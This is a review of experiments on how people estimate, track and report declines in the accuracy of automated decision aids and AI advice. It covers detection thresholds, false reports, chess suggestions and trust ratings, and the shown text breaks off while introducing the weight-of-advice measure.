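A lag in the user's estimate of the aid's accuracy does harm only while the aid is less accurate than the user and the user still believes otherwise. Suppose a user who is right 60% of the time follows the delta rule at a rate of 0.1. If the aid's accuracy fell from 90% to 50%, this user would still prefer the aid for about 13 cases and make one or two extra errors as a result. At a rate of 0.02, the user would prefer the aid for all 40 cases of the decline and make about four extra errors.

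Trust ratings may be less responsive than estimates of accuracy. Holland and Neyedli also gave immediate feedback, but their participants' trust did not follow changes in the aid's accuracy. Asking people how likely the next answer is to be right may direct their attention to the aid's record in a way that asking about trust does not. If so, the vessel task overstates how closely users track an aid's accuracy, because it made participants think about it after every decision.

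### Exposure and the visibility of errors

The students also had no other tasks. Strickland and colleagues suggest that operators with several tasks may stop tracking an aid when they are busy and fall back on their earlier opinion of it. Long experience could have a similar effect, because a user who has seen an aid work thousands of times has little reason to revise their estimate of its accuracy after each case. Such a user may behave more like the "if it ain't broke" model, reconsidering only when something goes badly wrong. The experiments that supported that model typically gave each participant thousands of trials, while the vessel task had at most 160.

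*The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (*Human Factors*, 2026) reports an experiment on how people's estimates of an aid's reliability depend on how much experience they have with it and how conspicuous its errors are. The experiment looked at whether people give higher estimates to more reliable aids and whether their estimates match the true figures. Someone who rates a 90% reliable aid at 75% and a 70% reliable aid at 60% does the first but not the second.

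More exposure helps some kinds of learner much more than others. If an aid stays 75% reliable, a user who averages every case will typically estimate its accuracy to within about 3 percentage points after 160 cases and within 1.5 points after 1,000. A delta-rule user with a rate of 0.1 will typically be about 10 points out after either number of cases, because old cases fade from the estimate. This fading also lets the delta-rule user respond far faster than the averaging user if the aid gets worse.

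Feedback in the vessel task showed the right answer, so every error was easy to see. Users who have to find errors themselves will miss some. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* describes an experiment in which a model was right half the time. Participants who were good at spotting its errors judged it accurately, while those who noticed fewer errors overestimated it. People also found errors harder to notice when they were rare.

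Missed errors also make a decline harder to detect. If a user notices only half of an aid's errors and counts the rest as correct answers, a fall in accuracy from 90% to 70% will look like a fall from 95% to 85%, and an ideal observer with the same information would need about 43 cases to detect it instead of 20. Rare errors are harder to notice, so users notice a larger share of them when they become more common, which partly offsets this effect. If a user noticed a third of the errors before the drop and half afterwards, accuracy would seem to fall from about 97% to 85%, and the ideal observer would need only about 26 cases.

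## Participants told to report when an aid or robot gets worse

Unlike the vessel experiments, two others asked participants directly whether a system's reliability had changed. In one, people inspected phone screens with an automated aid and pressed a button when they thought the aid had got worse. In the other, they watched a simulated robot sort objects and reported any change in how often it sorted them correctly. Changes were easier to detect in these experiments because participants knew that one was possible and were looking for it. Both experiments also included sessions in which nothing changed, so the researchers could count false reports.

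### Scratches on phone screens

Tan, Xu and Ma published the phone-screen experiment in 2026 as *Can humans timely and accurately perceive silent failures in automated decision aids?* Their 60 participants looked for scratches on smartphone screens in 12 scenarios. Each scenario began with a training phase, usually of 60 trials, in which participants learned how reliable the aid was. They then worked with the aid for another 100 trials, checking each of its outputs while watching for a lasting fall in its overall reliability. They pressed a "Failure" button when they first judged that such a fall had occurred.

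The aid was right on 75% or 90% of trials in training. In the monitored phase, its reliability stayed the same or fell by five or ten percentage points, and its errors were all misses or all false alarms. Each participant went through every combination once, so the aid got worse in eight of the 12 scenarios.

Participants reported larger losses of reliability earlier and more accurately. Their reports were slower but more accurate when the aid started at 90% than when it started at 75%. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) then reanalysed the raw data to find how large a loss has to be before people report it.

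They recorded whether each participant had pressed the button by trials 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, and fitted a curve for each of these points:

log-odds of having reported = intercept + slope × loss in points

The intercept describes how ready people are to report a failure when nothing has changed, and the slope describes how much each lost point adds. For an aid that started at 90%, the intercept at trial 100 was −2.359 and the slope 0.514. A ten-point loss therefore gives log-odds of 2.78, which is a probability of 94%. The other probabilities follow in the same way:

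| Trials monitored | 75% start, no loss | 75% start, 5 points lost | 75% start, 10 points lost | 90% start, no loss | 90% start, 5 points lost | 90% start, 10 points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 5% | 14% | 1% | 3% | 14% |
| 40 | 7% | 21% | 49% | 2% | 13% | 53% |
| 60 | 14% | 40% | 73% | 4% | 28% | 79% |
| 80 | 22% | 56% | 85% | 6% | 43% | 89% |
| 100 | 31% | 68% | 91% | 9% | 55% | 94% |

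These figures are for a typical participant, who is neither especially quick nor especially slow to press the button. After a ten-point loss, this participant has only a 14% chance of reporting it by trial 20, but more than a 90% chance by trial 100. If the aid has not changed, the participant still has a 31% chance of reporting a failure by trial 100 when the aid started at 75%, and a 9% chance when it started at 90%.

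### A threshold that falls as false reports rise

Tan and colleagues summarise each curve by a detection threshold, the loss at which half of participants would have reported a failure. Between trials 20 and 100, the threshold fell from 18.2 points to 2.5 for an aid that started at 75%, and from 15.7 points to 4.6 for one that started at 90%. The thresholds at trial 20 are extrapolations, since the largest loss in the experiment was ten points.

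Half of participants report a 2.5-point loss only because nearly a third report a loss when there is none, so the 2.5-point threshold isn't evidence of remarkable sensitivity. An ideal observer would need far more than 100 cases to detect so small a loss. The threshold can fall because people have seen more evidence, or simply because they have had more chances to press the button, which they can't undo.

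The fitted curves suggest that the extra chances matter most. If the slope had stayed at its trial-20 value and only the intercept had risen, the threshold at trial 100 would still have fallen to 3.5 points for the 75% start and 7.2 for the 90% start. The slopes got steeper, but the change was not statistically significant. If the trend in the intercepts continued past trial 100, the threshold for the 75% start would reach zero at about trial 147. By then, half of participants would have reported a failure in an aid that was working as it had in training.

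### Why a detection rate needs a false-report rate

A participant who pressed the button at trial 50 of every scenario would detect every decline without knowing anything about the aid. Real participants also differed greatly in how readily they pressed it, with a standard deviation of 1.9 on the log-odds scale in the fitted model. With an aid that started at 75%, a person one standard deviation readier to report than the typical participant has a 99% chance of reporting a ten-point loss by trial 100, while a person one standard deviation less ready has a 61% chance. But the readier person also has a 75% chance of reporting a failure when nothing has changed, compared with 6% for the more cautious one. Counting only detections would make the readier person look like a much better monitor, although in the model the two are equally good at telling a worse aid from an unchanged one.

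Because participants vary this much, the averages for the whole group differ from the typical participant's figures. False reports by trial 100 average about 38% for the 75% start and 18% for the 90% start, and detections of a ten-point loss average 82% and 86%, respectively.

False reports do more harm when real declines are rare. In the experiment, the aid got worse in two thirds of the scenarios, so about 84% of a typical participant's reports on the 75% aid would have been true. Suppose a factory runs 1,000 sessions of 100 screens each, and the aid loses ten points in 20 of them and never changes in the rest. The typical participant would correctly report about 18 of the 20 declines and falsely report about 306 of the 980 unchanged sessions, so only one report in 18 would be true. If the aid started at 90%, about 19 reports would be true and 85 false. A supervisor receiving these reports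 would soon stop acting on them.

Automatic monitors have the same problem. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) compared statistical tests meant to raise an alarm when a machine-learning system's input data change. For the smallest of four sizes of shift, a test based on the population stability index detected 40% of shifts, took 5.2 days and raised 1.6 false alarms on average. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected 30% and took 7.4 days, but averaged only 0.2 false alarms. Another detector raised no false alarms at any size of shift, but missed every shift of the two smaller sizes.

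### What the starting accuracy changes

When the aid had started at 90%, the thresholds were 1.5 points higher at trial 80 and 2.1 points higher at trial 100. Tan and colleagues suggest that early reliability builds a strong expectation, so operators attribute the first errors to chance and wait for more before reporting. The higher thresholds therefore may not mean that people are worse at noticing a decline in a good aid.

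At trial 100, participants were less likely to report a five-point loss if the aid had started at 90% rather than 75% (55%, compared with 68%), but slightly more likely to report a ten-point loss (94%, compared with 91%). The two curves cross at a loss of about eight points, so they don't show a general reluctance to report. Participants were also better at distinguishing a real decline from no decline when the aid had started at 90%, because they made far fewer false reports. A five-point loss multiplied the odds of a report by about 13 with the 90% start and by about five with the 75% start.

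Part of the reason is statistical, since errors are stronger evidence of a decline in an aid that used to make few. An unchanged 75% aid is also more likely to seem worse by chance. In a random run of 20 outputs, it makes at least seven errors 21% of the time, which looks like a fall of ten percentage points or more. An unchanged 90% aid makes at least four errors, which looks like a fall of the same size, only 13% of the time. So a participant who applied the same rule to both aids, such as reporting any apparent fall of at least ten points, would make more false reports about the 75% aid, even with no particular expectations of either.

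The statistics probably don't explain everything, and strong expectations may well have delayed some reports. But to show this, researchers would need to compare participants with an observer who sees the same errors and has no such expectations.

### Participants compared with an error counter

By the earlier formula, an ideal observer who wants evidence of 20 to 1 needs about 67 cases to detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to 80%, and about 121 to detect one from 75% to 65%. Half of the participants had reported these losses by about trial 40. By that standard they reported too soon, particularly with the aid that started at 75%.

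But the standard of 20 to 1 is arbitrary, and a better comparison is with an observer who makes false reports just as often as participants did. Suppose this observer knows the aid's original accuracy, recognises every error, counts the errors over all 100 trials and reports a decline if the count passes a limit. If the observer sets the limit to give the typical participant's rate of false reports, the results by trial 100 are:

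| Change in the aid | Typical participant reports it | Error counter reports it |
|---|---|---|
| 75% to 70% | 68% | 73% |
| 75% to 65% | 91% | 95% |
| 90% to 85% | 55% | 57% |
| 90% to 80% | 94% | 93% |

Participants did almost as well as the counter, which seems too good given that they had to spot the errors themselves and had learned the aid's original accuracy from as few as 60 examples. If the researchers fixed the number of errors in each scenario, as those who ran the vessel experiments did for each set of vessels, the errors would have varied less than chance errors do, and a decline would have been easier to see. The false-report rates are also uncertain, with 95% confidence intervals of about 20% to 45% for the 75% start and 5% to 15% for the 90% start. These intervals are probably too narrow, because the model treats five readings of the same scenario as separate observations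 and allows only for differences between people.

With those reservations, the data show no sign that people looking for a decline use the evidence badly. Participants made many false reports about the 75% aid mainly because they were willing to report on weak evidence, which was reasonable in an experiment where the aid usually did get worse.

### Declines through misses and through false alarms

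The fitted model does not include the type of error, so the thresholds combine scenarios in which the aid's errors were misses with scenarios in which they were false alarms. Other research suggests that the type of error affects how many errors people see and how seriously they take them.

In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019), 96 people monitored several automated displays that were right 70%, 85% or 95% of the time. Participants overlooked the automation's misses about two and a half times as often as its false alarms, and they detected fewer failures when they were busier. The experiment measured whether people caught individual failures, not whether they recognised a decline.

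Overlooking more misses than false alarms may delay recognition of a decline only modestly. Suppose a participant overlooks 10% of an aid's false alarms and 25% of its misses, and the aid's accuracy falls from 90% to 80%. If all the errors are false alarms, accuracy will seem to fall from 91% to 82%, and an ideal observer with the same information would need about 76 cases to detect the change. If they are all misses, accuracy will seem to fall from 92.5% to 85%, and the observer would need about 93 cases. Participants would need about a fifth more cases to detect the decline through misses.

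People may also need to notice fewer misses than false alarms before they lose confidence in a system. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants rated an AI system that looked for people near railway tracks. They rated it lower for misses than for false alarms, and by far the lowest when it missed people on the track directly in front of the train. They also rated a sequence of images containing errors as worse than its individual images, by 10.8 points for misses and 5.4 for false alarms. This effect may have been weak in the phone-screen task, because missing a scratch on a phone is much less serious than missing a person on a railway line. Where errors are dangerous, users may notice fewer of the aid's misses but also need fewer of them to decide that it has become unreliable.

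### A robot that sorts objects

Furuya and colleagues let participants decide how long to watch. Twenty students in virtual reality headsets watched a robot arm move each object from a conveyor belt into one of two coloured bins. Each pick took four seconds. The robot chose the right bin 25%, 50% or 75% of the time.

Participants pressed a button when they felt they understood how reliable the robot was. Its reliability could then rise, fall or stay the same. They pressed again as soon as they noticed a change and once more when they felt confident about the new level, then said whether reliability had gone up or down. At any of these points they could instead report that nothing had changed. Each of the nine combinations of starting and final reliability came up three times, mixed with ten distractor trials at random reliabilities that kept participants from learning the three values. The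 robot looked, sounded and moved a little differently each time so that participants would treat it as a new robot.

Participants gave their first response after a median of only four or five picks, and felt confident a pick or two later. Their final answer was right in 36% of trials when the robot's reliability had not changed, 48% when it had changed by 25 points and 67% when it had changed by 50. Random guessing among a rise, a fall and no change would be right a third of the time. Participants reported a change in 64% of the trials without one. They were right least often with a robot that stayed at 50% reliability (23%) and most often with one that fell from 75% to 25% (70%).

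The timing of participants' first responses shows almost nothing about whether they had noticed a change. The median was 15.4 seconds after a fall in reliability, 16.4 after a rise and 16.3 when nothing had changed. Responses were not significantly faster after larger changes. An ideal observer would need five or six picks to detect a fall from 75% to 25% and about 21 to detect a fall from 75% to 50%, so someone responding to the evidence should have taken much longer to report the smaller fall. In the researchers' statistical model, the robot's behaviour explained 0.3% of the variation in response times. Differences between participants explained about a third, as some people habitually pressed early and others late. Without the unchanged trials for comparison, a median delay of four picks would have looked like fast detection.

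### Too few observations, or poor use of them

Furuya and colleagues use probability to calculate how well participants could have done with so few observations, and conclude that they did worse. This comparison makes the task look easier than it was. When the robot's accuracy falls from 75% to 50%, the researchers assume that people should detect the fall if the robot makes five or fewer correct picks in seven, which happens 94% of the time. But a robot that stays at 75% also makes five or fewer correct picks in more than half of all runs of seven, so a person who followed this rule would report a decline in most trials where there was none. For the unchanged robot, the researchers assume that people should recognize that nothing has changed if it makes exactly five correct picks in seven, so they count the same result as evidence of both a fall and no change.

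A rule that a person could follow gives a fairer comparison. Suppose an observer watches six picks before the possible change and six after it, labels each set mostly right, evenly split or mostly wrong, and reports a change only if the labels differ.

| Change in the robot's reliability | Participants were right | The six-pick rule would be right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 58% |
| 25 points | 48% | 59% |
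| 50 points | 67% | 91% |

The rule does better in every row, though only slightly for the 25-point changes, which are hard to detect from so few picks however well the observer uses them. Participants therefore stopped before they had enough evidence for a reliable answer, and they also made poor use of the evidence they had.

They may also have rushed before the robot changed. Furuya and colleagues didn't record how long participants watched the robot at its starting reliability, and someone who watched only two or three picks would have had little to compare the later ones with. In *Detecting changes in dynamic and complex acoustic environments*, listeners were better at detecting a change in the statistics of a sound if they had heard more of it beforehand. Everyone in the phone-screen experiment had at least 60 training trials, which may be one reason they did so much better.

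Participants also had little reason to wait before answering, since a full session of 37 trials took about an hour and each early answer shortened it. Those who watched longer before answering were right more often, and viewing time accounted for about 44% of the differences in accuracy between the 20 participants. Watching longer may have improved their answers, but more conscientious people might both watch longer and pay closer attention. In the phone-screen experiment, the researchers set the number of trials.

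### Too hasty with weak evidence, too slow with strong evidence

General research on change detection helps explain why people can be too hasty in one task and too slow in another. In *Learning to detect change*, Li, Massey and Wu (2025) showed 240 students coloured balls drawn one at a time from a bin that began as mostly red and might switch once to mostly blue. They told the students how strongly each colour indicated a mostly red or mostly blue bin, and how likely a switch was before each draw. After every ball, the students estimated the probability that a switch had happened.

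The right answer depends heavily on those two facts. Suppose the first two balls are blue. If blue is only one and a half times as likely from the blue bin as from the red one, and the chance of a switch before each draw is 5%, the probability that the bin has switched is 17%. If blue is nine times as likely from the blue bin and the chance of a switch is 20%, the probability is 92%. The students' estimates differed too little between such situations. They responded mainly to the colors drawn and gave too little weight to how informative those colors were and how often bins switched, which Li and colleagues call system neglect. As a result, they tended to over-react to weak signals in stable conditions and under-react to strong signals in unstable ones.

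An aid's errors are signals of the same kind. After a ten-point fall, an error is 1.4 times as likely as before if the aid started at 75%, and twice as likely if it started at 90%. People who respond to errors in much the same way whatever the aid's starting accuracy will make more false reports about the 75% aid, as participants did in the phone-screen experiment. The robot watchers also responded in much the same way to different changes, taking about four or five picks to report a change whatever its size. That was nearly enough picks for the fall from 75% to 25%, but far too few for the 25-point changes. In the vessel task, the steepest falls gave very strong evidence within three or four cases, but participants' estimates took much longer to come down.

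System neglect predicts only how people's reactions in one situation will compare with their reactions in another. It is consistent with a group that always over-reacts or one that always under-reacts, so it can't predict how many false reports a particular aid will attract. It does suggest that experiments like these underestimate the problem of false reports. In both of them, a change was twice as likely as no change. Real aids presumably deteriorate much less often, and if people watching for a decline take too little account of its rarity, a larger share of their reports will be false.

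Practice may not correct system neglect. The students judged 20 sequences of ten balls from the same kind of bin, and after each sequence they learned whether and when the switch had happened. Their system neglect decreased only modestly. Some groups whose balls were highly informative improved significantly, but average performance across all groups did not improve significantly.

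## A sudden drop in chess advice and a slow decline in a colour task

In an experiment at Carnegie Mellon University, chess players received advice that switched from good to mostly bad between one puzzle and the next. In three experiments from Dalhousie University, an aid for judging colours got worse in small steps over a long session. The chess players soon received strong evidence of the change, while participants in two of the colour experiments received hardly any.

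### What the chess players could see

*Data on human decision, feedback, and confidence during an artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making* (Chong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 100 people who knew the rules of chess each solved 30 puzzles with suggestions from an AI. For half of the players, the AI made good suggestions 80% of the time on the first 20 puzzles and 20% of the time on the last ten. For the other half, the order was reversed. A good suggestion was the best available move according to the chess engine Stockfish. A bad one was the seventh best, and the researchers made sure it always left the player at a disadvantage.

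On each puzzle, players chose a move, saw the AI's suggestion and then made their final move. A message stated whether the final move was advantageous, and the player gained or lost five points. Players then rated how good they were at making good chess moves and how good the AI was, from "very bad" to "very good".

The players had no warning of the change in the AI's performance, according to *Human designers’ dynamic confidence and decision-making with an AI teammate*, Carnegie Mellon University's summary of the project. They also received feedback only on the move they finally chose. Those who rejected the AI's suggestion did not learn whether it was good, and those who switched to it did not learn whether their first choice would have been better.

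An ideal observer who saw whether every suggestion was good would need 4.5 puzzles on average to detect a fall in the share of good suggestions from 80% to 20%. An observer who followed four in five suggestions, and so learned whether they were good only in those cases, would need five or six. Some bad moves right after the change were therefore almost unavoidable.

### How far performance fell

Liu reanalysed the moves of the players whose AI got worse. Their final move was good on 70% of puzzles 11 to 20, 21% of puzzles 21 to 25 and 33% of puzzles 26 to 30. Their first moves, made before they saw the AI's suggestion, had no comparable drop in quality, so neither tiredness nor harder puzzles can explain the fall.

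A collapse of this size could have happened without any change in how players treated the AI. If they responded to good and bad suggestions in the same way just before and just after the drop, the figures of 70% and 21% imply that they ended on a good move in about 86% of puzzles with a good suggestion and 5% of puzzles with a bad one (0.8 × 86 + 0.2 × 5 is about 70, and 0.2 × 86 + 0.8 × 5 is about 21). Players apparently kept following the AI as before, even though most of its suggestions were now bad.

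Players may have learned to rely so heavily on the AI only shortly before its advice deteriorated. Liu repeated the analysis with all of the first 20 puzzles as the baseline, and the result implies that about 60% of final moves in that period were good. The figure for puzzles 11 to 20 was 70%, so it must have been about 51% for puzzles 1 to 10. Unless the puzzles got easier, players took some time to discover that the advice was worth taking.

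Liu counted a player as recovered if their performance on the last five puzzles was at least 90% of their own baseline. Of the 48 players whose baseline was high enough for the comparison, four (8%) recovered, and even they may have been lucky. A player whose baseline was seven good moves on puzzles 11 to 20 needed four good moves in the last five. Someone with a 33% chance of a good move on each puzzle would manage that about 4% of the time. A player with a baseline of six good moves needed only three in the last five, which would happen about 20% of the time at the same 33% chance.

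Noticing the drop could also hardly have helped players meet this standard. If players were no more likely to abandon a good first move than a bad one, the same figures imply that at most about 24% of their first moves were good. A player who spotted the change immediately and ignored the AI would then have made good moves on at most about a quarter of the puzzles. Even someone who always picked the better of their own move and the AI's would have succeeded on only about 39%, assuming the two were good or bad independently. Most of the loss came from no longer having good advice, which players could not replace however quickly they noticed.

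### Failing to notice and failing to act

The rise to 33% on the last five puzzles suggests that players had begun to adjust. Following every suggestion would have produced good moves 20% of the time, and ignoring every suggestion would have produced them no more than about 24% of the time. Players who beat both figures must have become more selective, unless the last five puzzles were easier or came with more good suggestions. The improvement came at about the point when an ideal observer would have detected the drop, but a player can reject a bad move on its merits without concluding that the AI has got worse.

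An earlier analysis of the same experiment suggests that part of the problem was that players could recognise that the AI was bad and still follow it. *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves* (Chong, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that players' decisions to accept suggestions depended on their confidence in themselves, not on their confidence in the AI. Poor AI performance lowered their self-confidence. Players often blamed themselves for bad results and so became more willing to take further suggestions from the AI that had caused them, which the researchers call a vicious cycle.

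The feedback may have encouraged players to blame themselves. It described the final move as disadvantageous and deducted points from the player, even when the AI had suggested it.

Still, continuing to follow the AI was not necessarily a mistake. If players' own moves were good at most 24% of the time, their low self-confidence was justified, and they had little to gain by ignoring an AI that was right 20% of the time. The same cycle would do much more harm to people who could outperform the failing aid.

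Self-confidence may also matter less in other tasks. The Carnegie Mellon researchers ran a parallel experiment in which people designed a truss, a load-bearing framework of bars, with suggestions from an AI. Confidence in the AI and self-confidence both affected whether designers accepted its suggestions, but in opposite directions. Only poor performance changed designers' confidence in the AI. Their self-confidence fell when the AI's accuracy changed, whether it got better or worse. They may have sensed the change and blamed themselves. In the vessel task, too, participants tended to accept advice when they rated the aid above their own answer.

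The chess players' ratings of the AI after each puzzle could help show whether they failed to notice the drop in its advice or noticed it and did not act. If the ratings dropped sharply by puzzle 25 while players kept accepting suggestions, they had noticed, and if the ratings stayed high, they had not. Liu's reanalysis covers the moves but not these ratings.

Players may also have lost motivation. To get a bonus, they had to score more than 40 points, which required good moves on at least 20 of the 30 puzzles. The average player whose AI got worse had made about 12 good moves by puzzle 20. That player needed eight more from the last ten, and so had little financial reason to work out what had gone wrong.

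The players whose AI improved seem to have gained less than the others lost. In Liu's model, the odds of a good final move fell about tenfold in the group whose AI worsened, relative to the group whose AI improved. The first group's own odds fell four- to sixfold, depending on the baseline, so the second group's odds must have only about doubled. One reason could be that feedback was incomplete, so players who had learned to reject suggestions did not find out when those suggestions became good.

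### A decline of ten points at a time

Well before the chess experiment, Wiegmann, Rich and Zhang changed an aid's reliability mid-session in *Automated diagnostic aids* (2001). The colour experiments spread the change over a whole session. In the original experiment, *Trust With Increasing and Decreasing Reliability* (2024), Rittenberg and colleagues asked people to identify the dominant colour in 300 images. One group's aid fell from 100% to 50% accuracy over six blocks of 50 images, and the other group's rose from 50% to 100%. The researchers told participants only that accuracy might vary by location, and gave them no feedback.

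Without feedback, each step of the decline was almost impossible to notice. A user who is right 70% of the time would, on average, agree with the aid on 35 of the 50 images in the first block, then on 33, 31, 29, 27 and finally 25. Chance typically moves this count by three or four, so a drop of two between consecutive blocks is very weak evidence of a decline. A user would have needed to compare the last block with the first to have reasonable evidence, and few people keep a mental tally for 250 images.

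Holland and colleagues report in their summary of the experiment that trust fell in both groups. In the group whose aid improved, trust kept falling throughout the 300 trials, even after the aid had become 100% reliable, according to Dalhousie's Cognitive and Motor Performance Lab.

Trust fell both when the aid got worse and when it got better. Part or all of the decline in the worsening group could therefore have come from something common to both groups, such as boredom with a long and difficult task, rather than from people noticing that the aid had become less accurate. Trust changed more with reliability among people with greater self-confidence, which is somewhat better evidence that some participants followed the aid's accuracy. If these people were also better at the task, their disagreements with the aid would have been a better guide to its accuracy.

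### Why trust fell in an aid that was improving

The lab suggests that first impressions of the aid persisted. People who began with an aid no better than guessing would have learned to rely on their own judgement. They would then have had little reason to check whether the aid was improving, and no feedback to make them reconsider.

Disagreements with the aid could have had the same effect even on attentive users. A user who is right 70% of the time will disagree with a perfect aid on 30% of images, and if they count every disagreement as the aid's mistake, they will think it is right only 70% of the time.

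An apparent accuracy of 70% may be too low to maintain trust. Yu and colleagues (2017) found that trust fell steadily only when a system was right 70% of the time. As a rule of thumb, the lab says that trust keeps falling when reliability is below about 70% and can hold steady above that. Such a threshold would arise if one error lowered trust as much as two or three correct answers raised it. By this rule, the aid in the rising group would have seemed below the threshold for five blocks and just reached it in the last.

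This explanation requires users to be overconfident in their own answers, and some evidence suggests that they were. Holland and colleagues repeated the experiment, asking participants to give their own answer before seeing each recommendation. On average, participants rated their confidence in their own ability at about 80 out of 100. Yet the researchers excluded 59 of the 139 recruits because each had got fewer than 56.7% of their first answers right.

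### Accuracy followed the aid when trust did not

Participants in the original experiment became less accurate as their aid got worse and more accurate as it got better. Holland and colleagues take this as a sign that people depended on the aid even as their trust in it fell.

Users' accuracy would also follow the aid's if they never adjusted to it at all. Suppose a user who is right 70% of the time switches to the aid's answer in half of all disagreements, whatever the aid's accuracy. This user will be right on 85% of images when the aid is perfect and 60% when it is guessing. The aid does harm only after its accuracy falls below the user's own, in the last two blocks. The user gains about 15 right answers in the first three blocks and loses seven or eight in the last two.

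The later experiments changed what participants did or saw before they rated their trust:

| Experiment | First answer before advice | Feedback | Trust | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rittenberg and colleagues | No | None | Fell in both groups | Followed the aid |
| Holland and colleagues | Yes | None | No significant change in either group | Final answers followed the aid |
| Holland and Neyedli | No | After every image | Steady in both groups, but higher with the aid that began at 100% | Followed the aid, more closely in the falling group |

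Holland and colleagues found that the rate of switching to the aid's answer fell by about three percentage points per block with the worsening aid and rose by about two with the improving one. Neither trend was significant on its own, but the difference between them was. Participants could also have produced this pattern by rechecking disputed images one by one.

Holland and Neyedli's version is the most surprising because users could see the correct answers. The worsening aid made no errors in the first block, was wrong on about one image in ten in the second, and was wrong half the time by the last. The first error was therefore enough to show that it was no longer perfect. Yet trust stayed roughly level, and people who began with the perfect aid trusted it more throughout than people who began with the guessing aid trusted theirs. By the end of the session, users apparently trusted an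 aid that was right half the time more than others trusted one that was always right.

That difference may be less certain than the statistical test makes it look, because the test appears to treat each person's results from the six blocks as separate observations. Inattentive participants may also have flattened the averages, since someone who clicks through 300 images without reading the answers will give much the same rating at the end as at the start. Holland and colleagues removed more than two fifths of their recruits for poor performance in the repeat without feedback, whereas Holland and Neyedli report no such exclusions from their 80 participants.

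### A sudden drop compared with a gradual one

The chess and colour experiments differ in the task, the feedback and the size of the change as well as its speed, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of speed. A fair test would impose the same total loss of accuracy all at once on some users and in steps on others, and give both groups the same feedback.

Suppose an aid starts at 90% accuracy and users see the right answer to every case. An ideal observer will detect a sudden fall to 50% after about six cases, by which time the aid will have made two or three more errors than it would have made at 90%. If the aid instead loses ten points every 50 cases, an observer watching for a fall to 70% will typically need about 60 cases, because the first drop provides so little evidence. By then the aid will have made seven or eight extra errors. A slow decline can therefore cause more errors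 than a sudden one before anyone could reliably detect it, even though each drop is smaller.

Users who don't detect a decline but do receive feedback, however, can adapt more easily if it is gradual. If a user updates an estimate of the aid's accuracy by the delta rule, the estimate might move a tenth of the way towards each outcome. When accuracy falls ten points every 50 cases, this user's average estimate is never more than about ten points too high, and it falls to roughly the new accuracy before the next drop. After the chess AI's fall from 80% to 20%, the same user's estimate would still be about 55% after five puzzles and 41% after ten. If the user's own moves were good 24% of the time, the user would keep preferring the AI until the end of the session.

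With feedback, people may miss a gradual decline without their estimates becoming very inaccurate. A sudden decline is easy to detect, but people who learn slowly will have badly wrong estimates for a while. Without feedback, people are poor at both detecting a decline and adjusting their estimates.

### Errors that come early or late

An aid that gets worse makes more of its errors late in the session, and people may judge late errors differently from early ones. In *Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid*, Sanchez argued that research had focused on an aid's error rate and almost completely ignored when the errors occurred. He and his colleagues returned to the question in 2014, looking at errors that came early, late or throughout a session.

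A newer experiment varied only the position and severity of a single error. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, showed 364 people 14 images, each with an AI's classification. Some participants played military operators looking for security risks, and others played social media moderators looking for images harmful to children. The AI either made no mistakes or wrongly flagged one harmless image, which came first, last or at a random position. The mistake was severe or minor, according to ratings from a separate group. Participants rated their trust in the AI once, at the end, on a scale from 1 to 5.

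Average trust was 3.01 when the mistake came last and 3.11 when it came first. The lowest average, 2.72, followed a severe mistake on the last image. The average was 3.35 after a minor mistake in the same place, so a late mistake seems to have lowered trust only when it was severe. One participant who saw the mistake on the first image wrote that the system "went from bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool."

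The evidence for an effect of timing is weaker than these averages suggest. Among participants who saw a mistake, timing was only just significant (p = 0.047), and its interaction with severity was not significant (p = 0.08). The significant differences between conditions all came from the military setting, where a severe mistake at the end lowered trust by about 0.85 points compared with no mistake and by 0.91 compared with a minor mistake at the end. But Freel and colleagues list no significant difference between a severe mistake at the end and one at the beginning, the comparison that would isolate timing. Each of the 16 conditions had only about 23 people.

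The results are also the opposite of Holland and Neyedli's, in which the aid's early performance had the lasting influence. Earlier robot experiments cited by Freel and colleagues disagreed in a similar way. In one, failures at the end of a task reduced trust most, while in another, severe errors at the beginning did. Session length could explain part of the disagreement. After 14 images, a mistake on the last one is fresh in the memory, and no later good performance has offset it. People who rate an aid every ten images for 300 images may settle on a rating early and repeat it.

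Neither pattern shows that users recognised a decline. One mistake in 14 images is weak evidence that an AI has got worse, and an AI that errs only on the last image is as accurate overall as one that errs only on the first. If the latest errors affect users' opinions most, a deteriorated aid could still leave a good impression by getting its last few cases right.

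## Degraded forecasting advice

Forecasts are harder to judge than chess moves or colour judgements, which researchers can mark right or wrong at once. Most forecasts are numbers or probabilities, the outcome may arrive months later or never, and a good forecast can look wrong. A forecaster who gives an 80% chance of rain should see a dry day after one in five such forecasts, so a single dry day is very weak evidence of a bad forecaster. Experiments on forecasting advice also tend to measure how far people follow it, so there is little direct evidence on whether they notice when it gets worse.

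If a forecasting aid starts giving a 90% chance to events that happen only 70% of the time, an ideal observer needs about 20 outcomes to detect the change. At one forecast a month, that takes about 20 months.

Numerical forecasts can reveal a decline sooner because the size of each error is also evidence. If an aid's errors follow a bell curve and their typical size doubles, an observer who measures every error needs about four outcomes to detect the change. An observer who only checks whether each error falls within the range that used to contain 90% of them needs about nine. But if the typical error grows by only a quarter, even the observer who measures every error needs about 50 outcomes.

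Users who care only about the decision they have to make may ignore how far off a forecast was. Short (2026), in *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, had students decide whether to close a school that should close for six or more inches of snow. If the forecast is three inches and five fall, staying open is still the right decision. If the forecast is four inches and six fall, the school stays open when it should have closed. Both forecasts are two inches too low, but a user who counts only wrong decisions will overlook the first error.

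### The weight of advice

In experiments on numerical advice, participants often make an estimate, see the advice and then give a final estimate. The weight of advice is the share of the distance towards the advice that they move:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a shop manager expects to sell 200 coats, an aid predicts 300, and she settles on 240. She raised her forecast by 40 out of a possible 100, so she gave the advice a weight of 0.4. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it.

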